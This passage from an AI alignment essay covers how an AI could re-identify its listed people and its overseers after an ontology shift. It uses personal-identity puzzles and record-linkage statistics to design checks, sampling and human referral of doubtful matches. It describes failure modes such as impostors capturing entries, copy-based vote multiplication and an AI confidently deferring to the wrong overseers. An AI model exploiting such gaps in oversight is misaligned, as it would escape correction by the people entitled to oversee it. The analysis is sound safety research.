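The worry goes back at least to the philosopher Thomas Reid, who, according to *The Quantum Identity Crisis* (Musser, 2022), imagined copying one mind into "two or twenty intelligent beings" who would all claim to be the same person. Suppose that in 2031 someone scans Ana without harming her and starts a working copy, and that the AI's list contains only Ana, Ben and Carl. The table gives each one's share of influence under four rules.

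| Rule for Ana's entry | Ana in her old body | The copy | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successor | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both, with full weight | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Both, sharing one weight | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The bodily original | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

"No successor" follows from Parfit's condition that nobody else may be continuous with the earlier person. It is a dangerous rule for a list, because anyone could silence Ana by copying her without her consent.

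Full weight for both has a real argument behind it. After the split there are two people with separate lives, and it seems unfair to give either of them half a say. But it lets people multiply their influence. On a list of $N$ people, someone with $m$ running versions gets a share of

$$\frac{m}{N-1+m}$$

With $N$ at 8.3 billion, a person who doubles their versions 33 times has 8.59 billion of them, or 50.9% of the total. If the copies are programs and each doubling takes an hour, one person could outvote everyone else within a day and a half, given enough computers. Even in less extreme cases, the rule would reward whoever could afford the most hardware.

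Sharing one weight removes that incentive, but it matters how the copies share it. If every version of Ana gets an equal share and one of her two copies makes eight more of herself, that copy's side has nine of the ten versions and 90% of Ana's influence. It would be better to divide the weight at each split, so that the copy who multiplies has to divide her own half among nine versions. Someone could still take half of Ana's influence by copying her against her will and raising the copy to want what they want.

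The bodily original rule blocks that theft. It treats a copy like a baby born after the anchor date, who is fully a person but isn't on the list. The people on the list could still decide to include copies. The rule doesn't settle cases where copying destroys the body, or where surgeons divide a brain between two bodies, as in Parfit's case. A workable compromise is to prefer the bodily original while she exists, and otherwise to divide her one weight among her successors at each split.

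David Lewis instead held, in "Survival and Identity" (1976), that a person is a whole life made up of momentary stages, and that two lives can share stages as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. On this view, if someone copies Ana in 2031, there were two people all along, and both sat in her chair on the anchor date. Nobody noticed because they shared every stage until the split. Parfit objected that if one of them dies soon after the split, that person wanted to survive and didn't, yet the two had only one set of thoughts between them before the split. Lewis answered that the shared wish could be a wish that at least one of them survive.

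An AI that took Lewis's view and gave every person a full share would have the multiplication problem again, because making a thousand copies in 2031 would mean that a thousand people had been in the chair in 2026. But Lewis also thought that we ordinarily count people who share their present stage as one. If the AI counts that way on the anchor date, Ana has one entry, which belongs jointly to everyone who shared that stage.

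Fixing each person's state on the anchor date removes nearly all of this problem for copies made later. The AI works out what Ana wanted as she was on 1 July 2026, when she had one body and one set of thoughts, and uses later copies only as evidence about her, so nobody gains influence by making more copies. If Ana had already been copied by that date, the compilers would have to decide whether to write one entry or two. If they announced the date in advance and gave each copy an entry, people would make copies beforehand.

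To extrapolate Ana's wishes, the AI may build a detailed model of her mind and run it. If her entry refers to whatever program continues her pattern, that model could also count as Ana, and the AI controls everything that happens to it. The entry should therefore exclude any version of Ana that the AI runs.

### Ben stops and restarts

Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool a patient to around 18°C and stop the circulation for about half an hour. The brain's electrical activity ceases during that time, but the patient usually wakes with their memories. If Ben has this operation, his program stops running while its stored state remains in his synapses. Under a tracing rule that required uninterrupted activity, Ben would count as dead and the man who woke up as someone new, which hardly anyone believes about surgical patients.

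Both rival rules can handle a short pause. Ben's memories and aims carry over, so psychological continuity holds, and surgeons keep the organism in a condition from which it recovers. An AI can still make a mistake if it applies infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory that determines which programs the universe runs, only to a moment during the pause, when it would find no Ben. If 100 million people a year have general anaesthesia for two hours each, an average of about 23,000 are unconscious at any moment. Most of their brains are still active, but a search for people who are thinking could miss many of them, so the AI should search a period of several days.

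Cryonics patients, some of whom Arbital includes in its base, have a much longer gap. Yudkowsky argues in *Timeless Identity* that fifty years in liquid nitrogen changes a person less than a night of sleep and forgotten dreams. He reasons that nothing stays the same at the most basic level of physics between one firing of a neuron and the next, so a long wait loses nothing extra. The pattern of synapses has to survive, and he compares freezing a brain with erasing a hard drive, which is harder than it looks because traces of old data remain.

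That deals well with the length of the gap, but the difficult question is how much damage the brain suffered before and during freezing, and he assumes it was preserved well enough. If it wasn't, a future machine might build a plausible person with invented memories, who would wake up sure of being Ben. Some animalists, like van Inwagen, hold that an organism must be alive to exist, but Sauchelli describes a version of animalism on which the frozen Ben would exist even as a corpse.

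Restarting people from backups adds another difficulty. Suppose the anchor-date Ben is a program with nightly backups, which crashes in 2031. He loses a day if someone restarts him from the previous night's backup and two years if they use one from 2029, but in both cases the restarted Ben continues the Ben of the anchor date. If the only surviving backup is from June 2026, the restarted Ben doesn't continue the Ben of 1 July. The two are branches from the same earlier man, so a strict tracing rule would leave the entry empty, even though the restarted Ben differs from the one on the list by only a few weeks.

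Fixing the state at the anchor date resolves the backup case, because a June backup is excellent evidence of what Ben wanted on 1 July. It also makes any later pause irrelevant. It doesn't help with people who were already in a gap on that date. For a patient frozen in 2015, the state on 1 July 2026 is the frozen brain, and the AI has to judge whether that brain still determines what anyone wanted. If the AI can't tell, it could keep the entry open without acting on it, since waiting doesn't make the patient harder to find.

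### Carl changes slowly

Suppose Carl keeps 99.99% of his memories, aims and traits from each day to the next, and that the losses are random. Each day's change easily passes Parfit's test, but after 60 years, or 21,915 days, he keeps only $0.9999^{21915}\approx 11\%$ of what he had. The AI's chain is unbroken, yet Carl as an old man may want the opposite of what he wanted in 2026. Doubrovinski's chains have the same feature by design. They are measured by their largest single step, so sixty years of small changes count no more than the largest change in any one day.

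The AI could instead compare Carl directly with his anchor-date self and require that at least half remain. On these numbers, he would fall below half after about 19 years. But then Carl in 2026 would be the same person as Carl in 2041, and Carl in 2041 the same person as Carl in 2056, but Carl in 2026 would not be the same person as Carl in 2056. Reid made this objection to John Locke's memory theory. In his example, a young officer on his first campaign remembers his childhood, and the general he becomes remembers the campaign but not the childhood. The standard repair was to connect the stages of a life through a chain of overlapping memories.

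Another option is to let the tie between a person and their later self weaken gradually. Cold Takes' *what counts as death* takes the view that one's relation to oneself in a minute is much closer than one's relation to oneself in ten years, but of the same kind. An AI could reduce Carl's weight as he changes, so that he has 50% of it left in 2045. Everyone else would lose weight too, and the young would lose it fastest. A child who keeps 99.9% of their weight each day would have 2.6% left after ten years, while an adult like Carl would still have 69%, so this rule would transfer influence from children to adults.

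Lewis considered the biblical Methuselah, who lived 969 years, and supposed that the links between his mental states died out after 137. He accepted a conclusion most people would avoid, that Methuselah was a great many overlapping people, each lasting 137 years. With a limit of 19 years, Carl's body would likewise contain many people on the anchor date, some of them about to end. Counting people who share a stage on that date as one again gives a single entry.

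Fixing the state at the anchor date keeps Carl's later drift from affecting whose wishes the AI uses. But in 2086 the AI may be acting on the wishes of a young Carl who no longer exists, while the older Carl protests. The extrapolation should remove some of that conflict, since the young Carl might well want his older self to have a say.

The problem also arises in the extrapolation, which is a long series of small changes. The AI imagines Carl learning one more fact, then hearing one more argument, and each new version is plainly still Carl. If he changed at the same rate as in ordinary life, a century of additional thought would leave 2.6% of the original. Yudkowsky was aware of this when he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, and he used the term "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person. The AI could limit that distance by comparing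 each extrapolated Carl with the Carl of 1 July 2026, as well as with the previous version. Someone would have to choose the limit, and a tight one would also prevent Carl from changing his mind about anything important.

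## Checking the matches and handling the doubtful ones

When the AI reports that it has found everyone on the list in its new world model, its overseers (the people who can correct or stop it) have to decide whether to let it act on those matches. They don't have the correct matches to check against, since the search was meant to find them. But they can look for particular kinds of mistake and estimate how many mistakes they have missed.

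### Five faults

| Fault | What has gone wrong | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | An entry points to nobody, although the person is alive | No candidate fits well, and nothing suggests a death |
| Merged | Two entries point to one person | There are fewer targets than entries |
| Split | An entry points to several things, although nobody has copied the person | There are more targets than entries |
| Swapped | Two people's entries have changed places | The numbers are right, but each body fits the other person's private records |
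| Captured | An entry points to an impostor | The target fits everything an impostor could have read, and little else |

Statisticians who combine administrative records already deal with two of these faults. *Securizing data linkage in french public statistics*, which concerns patients' records, calls a split a duplicate and a merger a collision.

The faults do different amounts of harm. A lost entry takes away one person's share. A merger does the same and also gives another person a double share. A captured entry gives a share to someone or something that the compilers never chose.

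### Tests of the whole list

The easiest test is to count the bodies that the entries lead to. Three entries for three living people should lead to three different bodies. If Ben's and Carl's entries both lead to body 2, the AI has merged them. The overseers should count before the AI applies any one-to-one assignment of the kind used in tracking programs. That assignment would move Carl's entry to the next-best body, perhaps a stranger's, and the count would then look right.

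A high match count doesn't show whether any of the matches are swaps or impostors. Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017), in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, tested a program that matched babies' hospital records with their mothers'. The program matched 99.6% of 72,817 babies to a mother, but 636 of them to the wrong one.

In a round trip, the AI translates each old object into the new model and then back. If it has merged two people, at least one of them won't return as themselves. But if it swaps two people on the way out and again on the way back, the errors cancel, as they do with de Blanc's maps.

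A longer route can expose a swap. Suppose the AI goes from its old object for Ben to body 1, then to a fingerprint file, then through the enrolment log back to an object in the old model. If it arrives at Carl, at least one of the three links is wrong. If each link has an independent 1% chance of swapping the twins, the route ends at the wrong brother 2.94% of the time. Another 0.03% of the time, two swaps cancel and the mistake goes unnoticed. *Approaches to Multiple Record Linkage*, by Sadinle, Hall and Fienberg, explains that people who link three or more lists usually do so two at a time and then have to reconcile the discrepancies. The overseers can use such discrepancies to detect wrong links.

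The compilers can also hold facts back from the search. They might seal one of Ana's iris images and her answer to a private question, and let the AI search with the rest of her file. The overseers then open the sealed part and check whether the body the AI chose fits it. If the sealed part contains 20 random bits, a wrong candidate has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching them. Ben's sealed facts must differ from Carl's. An impostor who copied the open part of the file should fail this check.

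Each sealed fact can be used only once, because afterwards the AI can search for a body that fits it. A list that has to survive ten ontology shifts needs ten sealed sets. The overseers also have to allow for recording errors. If 1% of sealed files contain a mistake and the overseers insist on a perfect fit, they will reject 83 million correct matches.

Another test is to compare methods that rely on different facts about the person. The AI could find Ana by translating its old object for her, by tracing her genome file back to the body it came from, or by following her forward from the anchor date. If two methods each pick the wrong person for 0.1% of entries and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about nearly 0.2% of entries, or 16.6 million people, but will almost never agree on the same wrong person. Twins are an exception, because two methods that both rely on DNA may both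 choose Carl for Ben's entry, and their agreement then adds no evidence.

Finally, the overseers can test the method on people whose identities they already know. They carry those people's entries across an artificial ontology shift, such as a change from a model of people to a model of cells, and count the mistakes. The hospital test worked in a similar way. Fifteen English maternity units had recorded each mother's and baby's health service numbers together, so the researchers already knew the correct pairs. Their program linked the same births without those numbers, correctly for 71,884 of the 72,817 babies, or 98.7%.

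The overseers can also plant mistakes by secretly swapping entries. If they swap 1,000 pairs and the other tests expose 990, those tests catch about 99% of such swaps. But a rehearsal measures errors only for people like those who took part, and volunteers would mostly be documented adults. A real ontology shift may also be harder than an artificial one.

### When to refer a match to a person

Some matches will be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Record linkage, the task of deciding which records in different files concern the same person, has a standard rule for such cases. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) sets out the rule, which is to declare each pair of records a match, declare it a non-match, or refer it to a human reviewer.

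The rule compares a candidate with an entry fact by fact. For each fact $i$, let $m_i$ be the probability that the two agree if they are the same person, and $u_i$ the probability that they agree if they aren't. The odds of a match are multiplied by $m_i/u_i$ if the two agree on the fact and by $(1-m_i)/(1-u_i)$ if they disagree. The product of these factors is the likelihood ratio for the pair.

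The overseers set limits on false matches and missed matches. They rank the possible patterns of agreement from highest to lowest likelihood ratio, then accept patterns from the top until they reach the limit on false matches and reject patterns from the bottom until they reach the limit on missed matches. A person reviews the pairs in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two error rates sends fewer pairs to review.

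Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic record linkage*, show how to turn the ratio into a probability, by multiplying it by the odds that held before anyone looked at the evidence. Suppose the AI has narrowed its search for Ana to 1,000 bodies, one of which is hers. The odds for each body start at 1 to 999. Her file contains three facts:

| Fact | $m$ | $u$ | Factor if it agrees | Factor if it disagrees |
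|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healed wrist fracture | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 0.051 |
| Rare blood group | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.010 |
| Dental X-ray | 0.90 | 0.005 | 180 | 0.101 |

If all three agree, the odds are $47.5 \times 99 \times 180 / 999$, or about 847 to 1. Suppose the overseers accept anything above 99% and reject anything below 1%:

| What agrees | Probability that the body is Ana's | Decision |
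|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.9% | Match |
| Blood group and X-ray | 48% | Refer |
| Fracture and blood group | 32% | Refer |
| Fracture and X-ray | 8% | Refer |
| Any one fact alone | At most 0.05% | Non-match |

A threshold that suits a town is too loose for the whole list. If every match were as certain as the one in the top row, about 10 million of 8.3 billion would be wrong. Matching someone from the whole world with a one-in-a-million chance of error takes 53 bits of evidence. The 33 bits needed to single someone out only overcome the initial odds, and the AI needs another 20 to reach the required certainty.

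Multiplying the factors is valid only for independent facts, so a program that used separate factors for genome, blood group, birthday and parents would be far too confident about Ben and Carl. *(Almost) all of entity resolution* describes how the rule evaluates each pair of records separately. It can therefore match two entries to the same body, so the overseers still have to count the matched bodies.

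The average accuracy of a match can be misleading for a particular person. Suppose a list has 1,000 entries, and one of them belongs to Ben, who has a living identical twin. A genome comparison finds 1,001 matching pairs, of which 1,000 are correct, so a genome match is right 99.9% of the time. But for Ben it is right only half the time. The original theory can handle this because it lets the factor depend on what the two records agree about. Agreement on a rare surname counts for more than agreement on a common one, and a genome match should count for much less when the file says that the person has an identical twin.

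### How many checks are enough

The overseers can't investigate 8.3 billion matches by hand, so they have to check a random sample. Suppose they check $n$ matches and find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

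Three million checks without an error therefore support an error rate below one in a million. On a list of 8.3 billion people, that allows up to about 8,300 wrong entries. One error in the three million checks would raise the limit to about 13,100. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year.

The arithmetic assumes the checks are reliable. If they expose only 90% of wrong matches, the limit for a clean sample rises to about 9,200. Checks that reuse the AI's own evidence may expose far fewer, because they will be wrong for the same reasons the AI was.

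### Errors concentrated in one group

The sample also doesn't show who the 8,300 are. If they are scattered at random, every nation and every group that shares an opinion loses about one person in a million, which would hardly affect what the AI concludes. If they make up an entire people, that people has no share at all. There may be nobody left on the list who knows what they want for their land, and the AI won't hear their objections because it isn't consulting them.

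Matching errors will probably be concentrated in certain groups of people, as they are in record linkage. In the hospital test, twins and other multiple births made up 2.9% of the babies but about a fifth of those linked to the wrong mother. They were linked wrongly 5.9% of the time, against 0.7% for other babies. Harron and colleagues also found more errors among babies from ethnic minorities and babies with missing data. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* reports 0.2% false matches and 4.1% missed matches in English records of children in intensive care, with ethnic minority patients again more affected.

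The same thing happens in other countries and for other reasons. *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research* describes a Brazilian project in which people whose records were successfully linked tended to be better educated, urban and White. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* reports that women were less likely than men to be matched correctly, and attributes this mainly to changes of surname. An AI with a model of bodies wouldn't need surnames, but any kind of evidence will be weaker for some groups than for others.

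A single sample of the whole list can miss such a group entirely. Three million checks cover about one entry in 2,770, so if the AI has lost every member of a people numbering 1,000, there is a 70% chance that the sample contains none of them. If one person in a thousand has a living identical twin, there are 8.3 million such people on the list and about 3,000 in the sample. Finding no errors among those 3,000 would show only that fewer than one in a thousand twins are wrongly matched, so all 8,300 undetected errors could be twins.

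The overseers should therefore sample each group separately, and check every member of the small groups. They can also compare the people the AI found with those it didn't, using any information in the anchor records about age, region and twins. If no register covers a people, there may be no records to compare, so the overseers would have to ask people who know the area.

### What to do with a doubtful entry

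Suppose the AI is sure about Ana and Carl, but thinks it equally likely that Ben's entry belongs to Ben or to a stranger who isn't on the list. The overseers could drop the entry, split its weight between the candidates, wait, or ask someone who can tell. These are the shares of influence that would result:

| Policy | Ana | Carl | Ben | Stranger | Held in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
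| Split | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Wait | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ask, and get the right answer | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping doubtful entries removes the groups that are hardest to match, such as twins and people without records. It would also let anyone silence Ben by making his identity doubtful.

*Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017) describes a precedent for splitting, a statistical method that keeps several candidate records, weighted by how well each fits, instead of settling on one. That works well for estimating averages. It also works if the AI's only doubt is which of two bodies is Ben's and which is Carl's, because half of each entry goes to each man and both end up with a full share. But it makes no sense for anything personal, such as Carl's refusal, which can't be half carried out. It also rewards impostors,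 because something that persuaded the AI it had a 1% chance of being each person on the list would get as much influence as 83 million people.

If the AI waits, it avoids giving anything to the wrong person, but everyone else makes the decisions in the meantime. The AI could avoid irreversible actions that either candidate would oppose, though with millions of doubtful entries that might rule out nearly everything. During a year of waiting, about 125,000 of 16.6 million people with doubtful entries would also die, at a death rate of roughly 0.75% a year, and the best evidence of what they wanted would be lost.

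Asking the person is often simple, since Ben usually knows that he is Ben. He might lie or be too young to answer, so the overseers also need other witnesses. Human reviewers are slow and not especially accurate. Eustat's *Record Linkage* describes a matching job in which 3,000 clerks worked for six months and had a false-match rate of 5%. In 1990, when a computer made 75% of the matches, 200 clerks needed six weeks and the false-match rate was 0.2%. At 50 cases a day each, 1,000 reviewers would need 11 months to settle 16.6 million cases.

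The AI can shorten the queue by first checking whether the answer matters. If both candidates for Ben's entry want the same thing, it can act on that wish without knowing which of them is Ben. Arbital's article on ontology shifts recommends asking rather than optimizing for a mixture of the possible matches, especially when different matches would lead to different plans. For entries still in the queue, a reasonable default is to wait and hold their weight in reserve.

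### Finding the people to ask

All of this assumes that the AI can find its overseers. After an ontology shift they may be as hard to find as Ben, as in Arbital's example of the AI that could find only quantum fields. The AI could ask someone else who its overseers are, but it would first have to find that person too, and so on.

Arbital suggests finding the programmers by looking for the agents that caused the AI's code, which is similar to Kosoy's precursor test. The code is a good starting point because the AI has access to it in any ontology.

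The people who caused the AI's code to be what it is still aren't quite the right people. They include a programmer who resigned years ago and a thief who altered the code last week, but not an ethics board appointed after the AI was running. The programmers could name successors, but the AI would then have to re-identify those successors too. Kosoy lists a related weakness in her own protocol. Once the AI is confident that it has found the right people, it defers to them only as far as the goals it has inferred for them require. An AI that was confident about the wrong people might stop asking questions.

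Some arrangements avoid the regress. The programmers could inspect the new model and mark where things are, which doesn't require the AI to find anyone, although they may have to repeat the work after every ontology shift. The AI could also keep its old model running until the overseers had approved the new matches, and use that model to find them when it had questions. Or the overseers could sign their instructions with secret cryptographic keys. Checking a signature is arithmetic, which doesn't change when the AI's model of physics does. But a valid signature shows only that someone holds the key, so the AI should require several keys from different people.

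### Whether a program can know when to refuse

The overseers can help only with the cases the AI refers to them, and an AI that confidently matched an ambiguous case would not refer it to them. A program that provably refuses to make a match whenever a case is ambiguous would therefore be valuable, but alignment researchers disagree about whether such a program is possible.

The debate concerns eliciting latent knowledge, in which developers train a program called a reporter to read the internal workings of an AI's predictive model and answer a question about the world, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. They train it on easy cases, which people can check. One group of researchers defined an automated ontology identifier as a method that always produces a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no, and that correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy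 ones. The second requirement is needed because a reporter that always answered no would trivially meet the first.

The group then argued that such a method would achieve more than seems plausible. We could add its correct answers outside the easy cases to the easy set and run the method again. If each run correctly answers at least one new case, the process can stop only when it has answered every case correctly. Some of those cases depend on what people care about. The group's example is an operation that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. The dog's organs are all in order, but it starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. Rotating the dog would have been harmless, and so would mirroring a diamond. To avoid calling the mirrored dog "healthy", the reporter needs information about what we value in dogs, which the training data doesn't contain. The group suspects that no method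 can offer this guarantee from a limited set of easy cases, but they haven't proved it or shown that the repeated process would ever finish.

One critic answered that a reporter doesn't have to decide every case. It could answer "ambiguous", and an AI making plans could choose only outcomes in which the diamond is clearly safe. Another objected that the argument begins with questions that have objective answers but ends with cases in which the meaning of the question is unclear, which it should have excluded at the start. A third thought that some extensions, such as direct logical consequences of the easy cases, are certain to be safe. The group replied that a program that can stop in the right place must already contain a good deal of information about our values, because we revise our concepts when they no longer serve our purposes.

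The argument against an automatic guarantee of correct matches assumes that the data contain nothing about values. It has less force for a list of people, where the question is whether this body is Ana. In the easy cases, the overseers can identify the person themselves. For harder cases, Ana's entry can state whether a copy counts as her and what should happen after a severe brain injury. But the compilers can write rules only for cases they have thought of, and a new world model may produce others. Even if someone proved the argument, it would rule out only the automatic guarantee. People could still examine the new model piece by piece and identify Ana in it themselves.
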